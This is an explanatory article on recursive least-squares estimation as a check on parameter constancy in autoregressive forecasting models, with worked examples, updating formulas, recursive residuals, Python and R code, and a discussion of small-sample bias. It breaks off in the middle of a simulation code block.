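# Recursive parameter estimation as a test of parameter constancy in autoregressive forecasting models

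## What recursive estimation checks, and why forecasts depend on it

Recursive parameter estimation is a way to check whether a statistical model's coefficients stayed the same over the sample period. An analyst fits the model to a short stretch at the start of the sample, refits it as each later observation is added, and plots the successive estimates against time. The procedure applies to regression models in general, but it has a particular use with autoregressive models, which forecast a series from its own past values, such as next quarter's inflation from inflation in the last few quarters. These forecasts assume that the past relationship will continue. If the relationship changed during the sample, coefficients fitted to the whole sample describe a blend of the old relationship and the new one, and the forecasts can be persistently too high or persistently too low.

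The Dutch Ombudsman began an investigation after poor predictions of the capacity needed for TBS treatment, the Dutch system of court-ordered psychiatric care for offenders. In *Tests for Constancy of Model Parameters Over Time*, Hjort and Koning (2026) applied their tests to the data and found a structural break, a lasting change in a parameter at some date.

### The model and its forecasts

The simplest autoregressive model, the AR(1), uses only the previous value:

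yₜ = c + φyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the value of the series at date t, c is a constant, φ is the coefficient on the previous value, and εₜ is an error with mean zero and variance σ² that past values do not help to predict. An AR(p) uses the last p values, each with its own coefficient:

yₜ = c + φ₁yₜ₋₁ + … + φₚyₜ₋ₚ + εₜ

This is also the default form in statsmodels' *Autoregressions*, the guide to these models in a widely used Python library.

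An AR(1) with φ between −1 and 1 fluctuates around a long-run mean μ = c/(1−φ). In an AR(p), the sum of the lag coefficients replaces φ in this formula. The size of φ measures persistence, or how slowly a shock fades. When φ = 1, the formula divides by zero. The series then has a unit root, which means that shocks never fade and there is no mean to return to.

The forecast one step beyond the last observation, yₙ, is c + φyₙ. To go two steps ahead, the forecaster puts the one-step forecast in the place of the value that has not yet arrived, and so on for as many steps as needed. The course notes *Forecasting the AR(1) Time Series Model* show that this chain reduces to a single expression for the forecast h steps ahead:

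ŷₙ₊ₕ = μ + φʰ(yₙ − μ)

The forecast h steps ahead is therefore the mean plus φʰ times the last deviation from it. The forecast error variance is σ²(1−φ²ʰ)/(1−φ²), which grows with h towards the variance of the series.

Suppose two series both have a long-run mean of 2, an error variance of 1 and a current value of 5. One has φ = 0.5 (so c = 1) and the other has φ = 0.9 (so c = 0.2).

| Steps ahead | Forecast, φ = 0.5 | Standard deviation of error | Forecast, φ = 0.9 | Standard deviation of error |
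|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 1.00 | 4.70 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.09 | 1.15 | 3.77 | 1.85 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.15 | 3.05 | 2.15 |

A forecast ten steps ahead retains more than a third of the series' current deviation from its mean when φ = 0.9, but only about a thousandth when φ = 0.5, so the forecast in that case is practically the mean.

The true values of c and φ are unknown, so forecasters estimate them, usually by least squares, which chooses the values that minimize the sum of squared one-step errors over the sample. A different sample from the same process would give somewhat different estimates, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. The estimate plus or minus two standard errors is an approximate 95% confidence interval, meaning that intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95% of samples.

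These intervals can be wide. The course notes fit an AR(1) to a series of inflation-bond yields and estimate φ at 0.854, with a standard error of 0.073. Two standard errors either side run from 0.71 to just under 1. Ten steps ahead, 3% of today's deviation would remain in the forecast at the lower end of that range and 99% at the upper end. The normal approximation behind the two standard errors is itself doubtful so close to a unit root. This uncertainty would exist even if φ had never changed, so anyone who watches estimates move over time has to allow for it.

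### What has to stay constant

Parameter constancy is the hypothesis that a model's parameters stayed the same throughout the sample. Dufour (1982), in *Recursive Stability Analysis of Linear Regression Relationships*, divides it into constancy of the regression coefficients and constancy of the error variance. For an autoregression, it also helps to separate the intercept from the lag coefficients, because they affect forecasts differently.

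A change in c alone shifts the long-run mean. Suppose the mean rises from 2 to 4 while a forecaster keeps using the old coefficients. Once the series has settled at its new level, the h-step forecasts are too low by 2(1−φʰ) on average. With φ = 0.5, the average error is 1.0 at one step and 2.0 at ten. With φ = 0.9, it is only 0.2 at one step, which is easy to overlook when the errors have a standard deviation of 1, but 1.3 at ten steps. A forecaster who monitors only the one-step errors of a persistent series may therefore be slow to notice a shift that makes longer forecasts much less accurate.

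A change in φ alters how fast forecasts return to the mean. If c is unchanged, the mean also changes, and near a unit root it changes a lot. With c = 0.2, a rise in φ from 0.90 to 0.92 raises the mean from 2 to 2.5, whereas with c = 1, a rise from 0.50 to 0.52 raises it only from 2 to 2.08.

The error variance does not appear in the formula for the forecast. Dufour points out that ignoring a change in this variance does not bias predictions, but it can make their confidence intervals and significance tests unreliable. For normally distributed data, Hjort and Koning track changes in the level and spread of the series separately. They sum the standardised deviations from the mean to track the level, and sum the squares of those deviations, after subtracting one from each square, to track the spread.

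In practice, the error variance and the coefficients may appear to change together. *Recurrent Barycenter Encoder* (2026) includes a stability check on an AR(4) for the North Atlantic Oscillation, an index of air-pressure differences over the ocean. The standard deviation of the model's residuals, computed over 180 observations at a time, rises and falls persistently throughout the period and peaks around 2019. The estimated lag coefficients also make a large swing at about that time. The paper interprets this as recurrent variation, which it considers more natural here than a single structural break, but acknowledges that the plots are "technically not a test for parameter change". This caution is sensible because a burst of large errors can move the estimated coefficients even when the true ones are constant.

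A formal test attaches error rates to the judgement about whether parameters are constant. Its size is the probability of rejecting constancy when it is true, which analysts commonly aim to set at 5%, and its power is the probability of rejecting constancy when it is false. Power depends on the kind of change. A test designed for one jump at a known date will usually detect that jump more often than a test designed to detect any kind of instability.

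Parameter constancy seems to fail often in economic data. In *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, Stock and Watson (1994) examined 76 monthly postwar US series, both singly and in all 5,700 ordered pairs, and found widespread instability in the autoregressive models. They also tried forecasting methods that let the coefficients adapt over time, but these had limited success in improving on autoregressions with fixed or recursively estimated coefficients. Evidence of instability is therefore a reason to distrust a forecasting model, but it doesn't show how to build a better one.

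### Recursive estimates and the choice of window

Diebold's *Elements of Forecasting*, a standard textbook, defines recursive estimation as estimating a model on a small sample, then adding one observation at a time and re-estimating until the whole sample has been used. This produces the recursive estimates, one set of coefficients for each date. Diebold concedes that "sequential" might be a better name, because "recursive" strictly refers to a shortcut that computes each new estimate from the previous one and the new observation. With modern computers, it makes little difference whether the analyst uses the shortcut or refits the model from scratch.

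Diebold suggests plotting the estimates to see whether they settle down as the sample grows, or instead wander, drift in one direction, or break sharply at one or more points. Two artificial examples show the extremes. In one, the true coefficient is constant, and the recursive estimate settles quickly while its variance shrinks. In the other, the coefficient jumps halfway through the sample, and the estimates clearly show the jump. Both examples regress one variable on another, with no lagged values among the predictors, and the contrast is clearer than an autoregression will usually provide.

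The sample in this procedure always begins at the same date, so it forms an expanding window. A rolling window keeps only a fixed number of the latest observations. Anatolyev and Kitov express the difference as weights in the least-squares calculation. An expanding window gives every observation a weight of one, while a rolling window of length w gives one to the last w observations and zero to everything earlier. Forecasters often call the expanding scheme "recursive". Expanding windows have been more common in macroeconomics and rolling windows in finance, perhaps because financial series tend to be longer.

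Estimates from the two windows respond to a break at different speeds. Suppose a series has a mean that rises from 2 to 4 after observation 100, and the analyst estimates only the mean. At observation 150, an expanding window holds 100 old observations and 50 new ones, so the estimate will be near 2.67. A rolling window of 50 observations holds only new ones and gives an estimate near 4. But the rolling estimate is less precise. It uses a third as many observations, so its standard error is about 1.7 times as large. That standard error stays roughly the same as the series grows, so the rolling estimate keeps fluctuating even when nothing has changed. Rolling plots also look smoother than the evidence warrants, because neighbouring windows overlap. In the North Atlantic Oscillation example, each window holds 1,000 observations and moves forward by 50, so neighbouring estimates share 95% of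 their data.

Djogbenou (2026), in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, gives a formula for this trade-off in regressions whose predictors include common factors extracted from many series and whose coefficients change smoothly over time. When the window contains R of the T observations, the error in the estimated coefficients is of order 1/√R + R/T. The first term comes from sampling noise and falls as the window lengthens, while the second comes from outdated observations and rises. The two terms balance when R grows in proportion to T to the power 2/3, so a longer history justifies a longer window but a smaller fraction of the data. If the coefficients never change, the second term disappears and there is no reason to discard old observations.

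The choice of window does not always matter much. *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions* (2026) used both windows to compare methods for forecasting with many series against an AR(1) benchmark. The two windows led to identical conclusions for the years before COVID-19 and to minor differences in relative performance afterwards. However, these results only show which method forecasts best, and the coefficients could have changed a good deal without affecting the ranking.

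### Origins of the method

Around 1950 several statisticians, including R. L. Plackett and M. S. Bartlett, published a formula for updating a least-squares fit with one new observation without repeating the whole calculation. Dufour notes that this updating scheme is a special case of the Kalman filter, a technique from control engineering. The procedure also generates recursive residuals. Each is the error of a one-step forecast made with the preceding estimate, divided by a factor that gives all such errors the same variance when the parameters are constant. According to Dufour, a historical note traced the idea of these residuals, in a not very explicit form, to a little-known 1891 work by Pizzetti. R. L. Brown, James Durbin and J. M. Evans, who knew of the residuals by the mid-1950s, used them to test parameter constancy in papers of 1968 and 1975, chiefly through the CUSUM test, which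 adds the residuals up over time. Nielsen and Whitby call the CUSUM tests a landmark and record that a related test was added to the misspecification checks in the econometrics program PcGive in 1986.

Dufour's 1982 article expanded the method from a pair of tests into a way of examining a model. It recommends plotting the recursive estimates, their changes from one date to the next, and forecast errors at several horizons, and comparing the plots for clues to the type and timing of any change. Dufour calls this approach exploratory and deliberately leaves the alternative to constancy vague. Dufour accepts that an analyst with a specific change in mind can usually find a more powerful test for it, and regards the two approaches as complements.

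According to Dufour, some instability may reflect real changes in behaviour. The article cites Robert Lucas's argument that people adjust their decisions when government policy changes, so coefficients estimated under the old policy no longer apply. But omitting a variable can also make the estimates unstable. Suppose y depends on x and z with constant coefficients β and δ, and the analyst leaves z out. The recursive estimate of β from the first r observations then centres on β + ψᵣδ, where ψᵣ is the coefficient from a regression of z on x over those observations. As r grows, ψᵣ generally changes, so the estimate changes too, even though β and δ are constant.

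Dufour goes further and suggests that one can always redescribe a structural change as the omission of the variables that caused the parameters to change. Such a broad claim is almost impossible to refute, but it is still useful advice. A forecaster who finds that a coefficient changes over time should look for a missing variable or a wrong functional form before concluding that the underlying relationship has changed.

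Dufour's exact results for recursive residuals assume predictors that are fixed or independent of the errors. The lagged values in an autoregression are neither, because each contains the errors of earlier dates. For these models, Dufour suggests fixing the lag coefficient at its full-sample estimate, estimating the other coefficients recursively, and repeating the exercise over a grid of nearby values to see whether the conclusions hold. Dufour admits that this is not very satisfactory, since estimating all the coefficients recursively is most informative. Nielsen and Whitby list later work that extended the CUSUM tests to models with lagged dependent variables, beginning with Ploberger and Krämer in 1986.

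## Computing the sequence of estimates

To compute recursive estimates, the analyst arranges the series as a regression with one row for each date. In an AR(p), a row contains the value yₜ, a 1 for the constant, and the p values before yₜ. The first p observations lack a full set of earlier values, so a series of 100 observations gives 96 rows for an AR(4). The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Fix the lag order p and build the rows.
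2. Fit the model by least squares to the starting sample, meaning the rows behind the first estimate, and store the coefficients and their standard errors.
3. Forecast yₜ in the next row with the latest coefficients, and store the forecast error, which is the actual value minus the forecast.
4. Add that row to the sample, refit the model, and store the new coefficients and standard errors.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no rows remain.

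Each row must be forecast before the model is refitted with that row included. Least squares adjusts the coefficients to fit the rows in the sample, so the error left after the refit understates how badly the model would have predicted the new row. The last refit uses every row, so the final recursive estimate is the ordinary full-sample estimate.

### A worked example

Take the series 2, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 1 and an AR(1) without a constant, so that φ is the only coefficient. The least-squares estimate from the data up to date t is

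φ̂ₜ = (y₁y₂ + y₂y₃ + … + yₜ₋₁yₜ) / (y₁² + y₂² + … + yₜ₋₁²)

The first row pairs the value 1 with its predecessor, 2, and gives an estimate of 2/4 = 0.5. The next row adds 1 × 1 to the numerator and 1² to the denominator, so the estimate becomes 3/5 = 0.6.

| Date | Previous value | New value | Numerator | Denominator | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.600 |
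| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 6 | 0.500 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | 4 | 7 | 0.571 |
| 7 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 0.375 |

A starting sample of one row keeps the arithmetic short, but a real plot would begin much later.

### The updating formula

Instead of refitting from scratch, the analyst can correct the old estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + gain × forecast error

The forecast error from step 3 is here yₜ − φ̂ₜ₋₁yₜ₋₁. The gain is the change in the estimate per unit of forecast error. Here it equals yₜ₋₁/Sₜ, where Sₜ is the denominator after adding the new row.

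At date 7, the old estimate is 0.571 and the previous value is −1, so the forecast is −0.571. The actual value is 1, so the error is 1.571. The gain is −1/8, and the new estimate is 0.571 − 1.571/8 = 0.375, as in the table. The gain is negative because the previous value was negative. When φ is positive, the forecast after a negative value is also negative, so an unexpectedly high value is evidence for a lower φ.

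The two methods always agree. The old numerator equals Sₜ₋₁φ̂ₜ₋₁, so the new numerator is Sₜ₋₁φ̂ₜ₋₁ + yₜ₋₁yₜ. Since Sₜ₋₁ = Sₜ − yₜ₋₁², this equals Sₜφ̂ₜ₋₁ + yₜ₋₁(yₜ − φ̂ₜ₋₁yₜ₋₁). Dividing by Sₜ gives exactly the updating formula.

With several coefficients, let xₜ be the column containing the 1 and the p lagged values, and let bₜ be the column of estimates. The gain is now a column too, Pₜxₜ, in which the matrix Pₜ takes the place of 1/Sₜ. It is the inverse of the sum of xₛxₛ′ over all rows so far (the prime turns a column into a row). A single forecast error therefore moves the constant and every lag coefficient at once, each by its own gain. Pollock (2005), in *Recursive Estimation in Econometrics*, shows that the equivalence still holds. Multiplying the updating formula by the inverse of Pₜ gives

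Pₜ⁻¹bₜ = Pₜ₋₁⁻¹bₜ₋₁ + xₜyₜ

so each step only adds the new row's contribution to the sums that ordinary least squares uses. The computational saving comes from a formula for Pₜ itself:

Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ − Pₜ₋₁xₜxₜ′Pₜ₋₁ / (1 + xₜ′Pₜ₋₁xₜ)

The divisor is a single number, so the computer does not have to invert a matrix at every step. Pollock traces the method to a brief passage in papers Carl Friedrich Gauss wrote in the 1820s. Other statisticians ignored the passage until Plackett rediscovered the method in 1950.

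Each new point normally moves the estimate less as the sample grows, because the gain's denominator Sₜ keeps accumulating squares while yₜ₋₁ stays within its usual range. In the example, the size of the gain falls from 1/5 at date 3 to 1/6, 1/7 and 1/8 at dates 4, 6 and 7. It is zero at date 5 because a previous value of zero carries no information about φ. In a long stationary AR(1), the typical change at date t is roughly √(1−φ²)/t. With φ = 0.5, that is about 0.04 at the 20th observation and 0.004 at the 200th. The standard error at the 200th observation is still about 0.06, so the line looks smooth well before the estimate is precise.

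A large forecast error can change the estimate substantially even when the gain is small. The last step of the example has the smallest nonzero gain but the largest change in the estimate, because its error is more than one and a half times as large as any earlier one. In an autoregression, an outlier can also affect the next update, where it becomes the previous value and usually makes the gain larger than normal.

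### Recursive residuals

Raw forecast errors from different dates are not directly comparable, because the early forecasts use less precise coefficients. If the parameters are constant and the regressors are fixed numbers, the variance of the forecast error is σ²(1 + xₜ′Pₜ₋₁xₜ). The 1 in the bracket represents the new error εₜ, and the other term represents the uncertainty in the estimated coefficients. The recursive residual removes this difference in variance:

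wₜ = (yₜ − xₜ′bₜ₋₁) / √(1 + xₜ′Pₜ₋₁xₜ)

For the AR(1) without a constant, the scaling factor is √(1 + yₜ₋₁²/Sₜ₋₁). At date 7 it is √(1 + 1/7) = 1.069, so the recursive residual is 1.571/1.069 = 1.470. The factor approaches 1 as a stationary series gets longer.

The square of each recursive residual equals the increase in the residual sum of squares when the new row is added. In the example, the five squares add to 3.875, which is also the residual sum of squares from the full-sample fit. The analyst can therefore update the estimate of σ² along with the coefficients.

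With fixed regressors, normal errors and constant parameters, the recursive residuals are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². Ordinary residuals are not independent, because they all depend on the same fitted coefficients. Dufour also uses the recursive residuals to standardise the changes in the estimates. In a model with one coefficient, the standardised change equals the recursive residual, with its sign reversed if the regressor is negative. The regressor is negative at dates 6 and 7 of the example, so the recursive residuals of −0.46 and 1.47 give standardised changes of 0.46 and −1.47.

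This reversal is useful when a series crosses zero repeatedly. If φ rises steadily, the forecasts tend to be too low after positive values and too high after negative ones. The recursive residuals then change sign with the series and may look harmless, while the standardised changes are positive on average. Dufour derived this for a fixed regressor, but the reasoning suggests that plotting both quantities is also useful for an autoregression around zero.

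Dufour proposes further residuals from predictions that use coefficients estimated two or more periods earlier. These are more sensitive to many kinds of parameter change, although neighbouring residuals are correlated even when the parameters are constant. In an autoregression, the calculation still uses the actual previous value, which a forecaster would not have known when the coefficients were estimated, so these residuals are not true multi-step forecast errors.

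When the regressors are lagged values, the recursive residuals are no longer exactly independent. With fixed regressors, each residual is a weighted sum of the errors, with fixed weights that make the correlations between residuals cancel. In an autoregression, the weights depend on the errors. In the example, the error at date 7 helped bring the series to 1. At date 8, that value would be the regressor and affect the forecast, the gain and the scaling factor. Each error therefore affects later residuals through the weights as well as through the estimate, so the correlations need not cancel.

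The problem fades in long samples because the recursive residual approaches εₜ as the estimates approach the true coefficients. Nielsen and Whitby (2012), in *A Joint Chow Test for Structural Instability*, divided the squared recursive residual by an error variance estimated from the preceding rows. They proved that, with normal errors, this ratio has its usual distribution in large samples, whether the series is stationary, has a unit root or is explosive (meaning that shocks grow over time). In the explosive case, however, the residuals remain dependent on each other. Alt, Kramer and Ploberger (1988), in *Testing for Structural Change in Dynamic Models*, proved that the CUSUM test on these residuals keeps its significance level in large samples when the regressors include lagged values. These large-sample results offer little reassurance about the first 20 or 30 estimates on a plot.

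### Choices that change the output

**Error variance.** A standard error requires an estimate of σ², either from the rows used so far or from the full sample. In the worked example, the standard error is the square root of that estimate divided by Sₜ, and the two estimates give quite different standard errors.

| Date | Estimate | Standard error, variance from rows so far | Standard error, variance from full sample |
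|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | undefined | 0.440 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.394 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.204 | 0.359 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.289 | 0.359 |
| 6 | 0.571 | 0.247 | 0.333 |
| 7 | 0.375 | 0.311 | 0.311 |

With the full-sample variance, the standard error can only fall or stay level as rows are added. With the variance estimated from the rows so far, it rises when a large error arrives, and its earliest values are erratic. Estima, the company behind the econometrics program RATS, demonstrates the version that re-estimates the variance at each step, and stores the history of the coefficients, their standard errors and the error standard deviation. Re-estimating the variance reproduces what a forecaster could have known at each date. The full-sample variance is steadier, but it lets later events affect the early standard errors. If the coefficients changed halfway through the sample, the poor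 fit will inflate the variance estimate and make the early estimates look less precise than they were. Both versions are worth computing, and a conclusion that depends on which one is used should be distrusted.

Diebold chooses the lag order p by minimising the Akaike or Schwarz criterion, both of which balance closeness of fit against the number of coefficients. The analyst could choose p once or at every step. It should stay fixed in a check on constancy, because the coefficient on the previous value has a different meaning in models of different order. Suppose the true process is an AR(2) with φ₁ = 0.5 and φ₂ = 0.3. An AR(1) fitted to a long sample gives a coefficient near 0.5/(1 − 0.3) = 0.71. If the criterion switches from one lag to two partway through, the plotted coefficient falls from about 0.71 to about 0.50, although the process has not changed. Reselecting p makes more sense for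 measuring how well a forecaster would have done, since a choice based on the full sample uses data the forecaster would not yet have had.

**Data vintage.** Statistical agencies revise many economic series after first publishing them. Today's revised data form one fixed set of rows, but reproducing past forecasts requires the data as they stood at each date. Earlier rows can then change whenever a new one arrives, and because the updating formula works only if they stay fixed, the model must be fully refitted at each step. Revisions alone can also change the estimates. If an agency revised the first value of the example from 2 to 1, the estimate at date 6 would be 0.75 instead of 0.571. Revised data are the natural choice for testing whether a relationship changed, but the latest observations have usually gone through fewer revisions than the rest.

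The analyst can also run the recursion backward, starting with the last rows and adding earlier ones. Dufour recommends this as a cross-check, especially for a change near the beginning of the sample. If a coefficient changes after 20 of 200 observations, a forward recursion has only 20 observations for estimating the old value before the change, while a backward recursion has 180 for estimating the new value before it reaches the old regime. Hawkins (1987), in *Diagnosis of some model deficiencies using recursive residuals*, found recursive residuals much more effective than ordinary ones when the model holds at one end of the data.

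To run the recursion backward for an autoregression, the analyst should reverse the order of the rows but leave each row intact, so that the model still regresses yₜ on yₜ₋₁. In the example, this gives estimates of −1, 0, 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.375, ending at the same value as the forward recursion. Reversing the series would instead regress each value on the one that follows it, and the final estimate would be 0.6. Even with the rows intact, backward residuals are harder to interpret than forward ones. The later rows contain the effects of εₜ, so the coefficients used to predict yₜ already depend on εₜ. The large-sample results for the forward recursion therefore do not automatically apply.

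### Software

In Python, the `RecursiveLS` class in statsmodels produces the estimates for the worked example in a few lines:

```python
import numpy as np
import statsmodels.api as sm

y = np.array([2, 1, 1, 0, -1, -1, 1], dtype=float)
res = sm.RecursiveLS(y[1:], y[:-1]).fit()

res.recursive_coefficients.filtered[0]             # estimates
np.sqrt(res.recursive_coefficients.filtered_cov[0, 0])  # standard errors
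res.resid_recursive[1:]                            # recursive residuals
```

For a larger model, the second argument of `RecursiveLS` becomes a matrix with a column of ones and a column for each lag. Fulton's code in *Source code for statsmodels.regression.recursive_ls* estimates the error variance from all the data, then runs the recursion again with that variance held fixed, so the standard errors are those in the last column of the table above. Another statsmodels function, `recursive_olsresiduals`, returns the coefficients, predictions and residuals together, and its `skip` argument sets the length of the starting sample.

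In R, a loop gives the coefficients, and the package strucchange gives the recursive residuals:

```r
library(strucchange)
y <- c(2, 1, 1, 0, -1, -1, 1)
d <- data.frame(y = y[-1], lag1 = y[-7])

sapply(1:6, function(i) coef(lm(y ~ lag1 - 1, data = d[1:i, ])))
recresid(y ~ lag1 - 1, data = d)
```

The `-1` in the model formula removes the constant. According to the package's help page *Recursive Residuals*, `recresid` starts with an ordinary fit and then applies the updating formula. Because rounding errors can be a problem in very small samples, it also refits the model from scratch until the two results agree within a small tolerance, then uses only the updating formula.

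The package also has a function, `efp`, whose option `type = "RE"` ("recursive estimates") returns the difference between each recursive estimate and the full-sample estimate, scaled for use in a test, rather than the coefficients themselves (Zeileis, Leisch and colleagues, 2002, *strucchange*). By their formula, the estimate of 0.571 at date 6 becomes 0.54, and the last value is always zero. The help page *Empirical Fluctuation Processes* applies this option to the logarithm of monthly British driver casualties from 1970 to 1984, with the values one month and twelve months earlier as regressors. The example builds the two lagged columns by hand, which is the safest approach for any model with more than one lag.

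The first few stored estimates can be meaningless in either language. statsmodels' *Recursive least squares* fits a model of world copper consumption with five coefficients to 25 annual observations, and prints all 25 estimates of the constant. The first four depend on how the program initialises the recursion, because fewer than five observations cannot determine five coefficients. The fifth comes from an exact fit to five observations. It is −51,475, compared with −4,169 for the sixth and −6,562 for the last. The program's plotting function omits the first five estimates, but the line still starts at the sixth, which uses only one more observation than there are coefficients.

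## Choosing how many observations to start with

An AR(p) with a constant has p+1 coefficients, so least squares needs at least p+1 rows, or 2p+1 observations including the p values before the first row. With only that many observations, the model fits every row exactly, so a standard error requires at least one more. An AR(1) needs three observations for an estimate and four for a standard error, while an AR(4) needs nine for an estimate and ten for a standard error.

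These minimums guarantee only that the estimates can be computed. With three observations, the AR(1) estimate is the ratio of two successive changes, (y₃ − y₂)/(y₂ − y₁). If the series is stationary and has normal errors, this ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance. Its median is −(1−φ)/2. When φ = 0.9, the median estimate is −0.05, and the middle half of the estimates runs from −1.05 to 0.95. When φ = 0.5, the middle half runs from −1.22 to 0.72. The two ranges overlap so much that the estimate barely helps to distinguish the two cases. A fourth observation makes it possible to compute a standard error, but with only one residual degree of freedom (the number of rows minus the number of coefficients). In an ordinary regression, a 95% interval would then extend 12.7 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of about two.

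Changing the estimator does not help much with series this short. Krone, Albers and Timmerman (2015), in *A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series*, compared least squares, maximum likelihood, Bayesian estimation and two simpler methods on simulated series of 10 to 100 observations. All of them performed poorly with 10 observations.

### Sampling error and bias

Early estimates scatter widely around their average, and that average is itself too low when φ is positive. The scatter is sampling error. In an AR(1) with n observations, its standard deviation is roughly

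√((1−φ²)/n)

This follows from the usual regression formula for the variance of a coefficient estimate, which divides the error variance σ² by the sum of squared deviations of the regressor. The regressor here is the series' own past, with variance σ²/(1−φ²), so the sum is about nσ²/(1−φ²) and the variance of the estimate is about (1−φ²)/n. A persistent series has a smaller standard error because it varies more around its mean.

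The shortfall in the average is bias. For least squares with an estimated mean, it is roughly

average estimate − φ ≈ −(1+3φ)/n

Kendall (1954) and Marriott and Pope (1954) published this result, and Shaman and Stine (1988) extended it to higher-order models. Van Giersbergen (2004), in *On the Effect of Deterministic Terms on the Bias in Stable AR*, splits the bias into −(1+φ)/n from estimating the intercept and −2φ/n from using lagged values as regressors.

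The intercept matters because a persistent series can stay above its long-run mean for the whole of a short sample. Least squares measures deviations from the sample average, which always has observations on both sides. The series therefore appears to return to its mean more often than it does, which lowers the estimate of φ. Subtracting the averages adds −(Σyₜ₋₁)(Σεₜ)/n to the numerator of the estimation error. Each error changes the sum of later values by about 1/(1−φ) times its size, so the two sums tend to have the same sign, and the added term averages −σ²/(1−φ). Dividing by nσ²/(1−φ²) gives −(1+φ)/n.

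The other part of the bias remains even when the analyst knows that the mean is zero. The estimation error is then Σyₜ₋₁εₜ/Σyₜ₋₁², whose numerator averages zero. When φ is positive, errors that make the numerator positive push the series away from its mean, where it stays for a while and makes the denominator larger. Errors that make the numerator negative bring the series back towards its mean and leave the denominator smaller. Division therefore shrinks overestimates more than underestimates, so the average estimate is below φ. Simulations in *Empirical bias-reducing adjustments to estimating functions* (2020) match the formula for this part alone, 2φ/n. With a true coefficient of 0.9, the average shortfall is 0.037 at 50 observations, 0.019 at 100 and 0.011 at 200, while the formula gives 0.036, 0.018 and 0.009.

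| Observations | Standard error, φ = 0.5 | Bias | Average estimate | Standard error, φ = 0.9 | Bias | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 | −0.37 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.19 | −0.13 | 0.38 | 0.10 | −0.19 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.12 | −0.05 | 0.45 | 0.06 | −0.07 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.48 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.86 |
| 200 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.88 |

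Bias falls in proportion to 1/n and the standard error only in proportion to 1/√n, so the standard error eventually becomes the larger of the two. This takes about eight observations when φ = 0.5 and 72 when φ = 0.9. Until then, the error in a typical estimate comes mainly from downward bias.

Adding a linear trend makes the bias worse. According to van Giersbergen, it doubles the part due to the intercept, bringing the total to −(2+4φ)/n. With φ = 0.9 and 50 observations, the average shortfall rises from 0.07 to 0.11. In an AR(2), the intercept alone lowers the estimates of both lag coefficients by an average of (1+φ₂)/n. For the Yule–Walker method, which estimates φ from the series' autocorrelation and is the default in R's `ar` function, Krone and colleagues give a bias of −(1+4φ)/n. Recursive estimates from that function would therefore start lower than those from a regression and climb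 further.

### An upward drift with no change behind it

Suppose φ is 0.9 throughout a sample of 200 observations, and the plot begins at observation 20. The average estimate then rises from about 0.72 to 0.88. Two thirds of the rise occurs before observation 50, so the typical path is steep at first and then levels off. Readers could easily mistake this path for evidence that the series became more persistent early on and that its persistence then stabilized.

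Individual paths vary around this average, but most should rise. The estimate at observation 200 uses all the data behind the estimate at observation 20, so the variance of the change between them is roughly the difference between their variances. The change therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.09, compared with an expected rise of 0.17.

The apparent change would affect forecasts if it were real. A coefficient of 0.72 leaves 4% of today's deviation from the mean in a forecast ten steps ahead, while one of 0.88 leaves 28%. A forecaster who thought the change was real might discard the early data as belonging to a less persistent regime. Re-estimating the model on the shorter sample would then increase the bias.

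The estimated constant drifts as well. The constant equals μ(1−φ), so an estimate of φ that is too low goes with a constant that is too far from zero. With a long-run mean of 2, the true constant is 0.2, but a coefficient of 0.72 implies a constant of about 0.57. Because one estimate falls as the other rises, the plot of the constant should not count as independent confirmation of the plot of the coefficient. Dou, Ariens and colleagues, who study short series in psychology, derive the effect of the small-sample bias on the constant as well as on the coefficient and its variance.

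An analyst can try to remove the drift by correcting each estimate. Solving the bias formula for φ gives

corrected estimate = (n × estimate + 1)/(n − 3)

At 20 observations, this correction turns 0.715 into 0.9, the right value. It also turns 0.8 into exactly 1, so any estimate above 0.8 implies an explosive series once corrected, and it makes the standard error 18% larger. Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020), in *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, consider such a linear correction too inaccurate for small samples and build one from simulations instead. For series of 15 observations, their correction almost eliminates the average bias of −0.08 in the maximum likelihood estimates, but it raises their variance from 0.055 to 0.084 and slightly increases the typical error. At 30 observations, these drawbacks almost disappear. Correcting a path therefore removes most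 of its artificial slope but does not make its first few points more reliable. Some interval methods also include a bias correction.

### Where the approximations fail

The bias formula drops terms that shrink faster than 1/n, which are not negligible in very short samples. Sørbye and colleagues averaged the bias of maximum likelihood, which behaves much like least squares here, over values of φ from −0.95 to 0.95. They found an average bias of −0.080 with 15 observations and −0.037 with 30. Over that symmetric range, the formula averages −1/n, or −0.067 and −0.033, so it understates the bias by about a sixth at 15 observations and a tenth at 30. The first row of the table above is therefore only a rough guide.

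The formula also becomes less accurate as φ approaches 1, as van Giersbergen warns. Yu found in *Bias in the Estimation of the Mean Reversion Parameter in Continuous Time* that a similar formula for a continuous-time model works badly when the series returns to its mean slowly, which is realistic for financial data. Abadir (2009) derived a separate approximation for the unit root, φ = 1, in *Ols Bias in a Nonstationary Autoregression*. The standard error formula fails at that value because it gives zero, while the tabulated values that van Giersbergen quotes show that 5% of estimates from 100 observations fall below 0.86.

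Simulation avoids both approximations. The following code prints the average and standard deviation of the least-squares estimate at each length:

```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
phi, reps = 0.9, 20000
for n in (10, 20, 50, 100, 200):
    y = np.empty((reps, n))
    y[:, 0] = rng.normal(size=reps) / np.sqrt(1 - phi**2)
    for t in range(1, n):
        y[:, t] = phi * y[:, t-1] + rng.normal(size=reps)
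    x, z = y[:, :-1], y[:, 1:]
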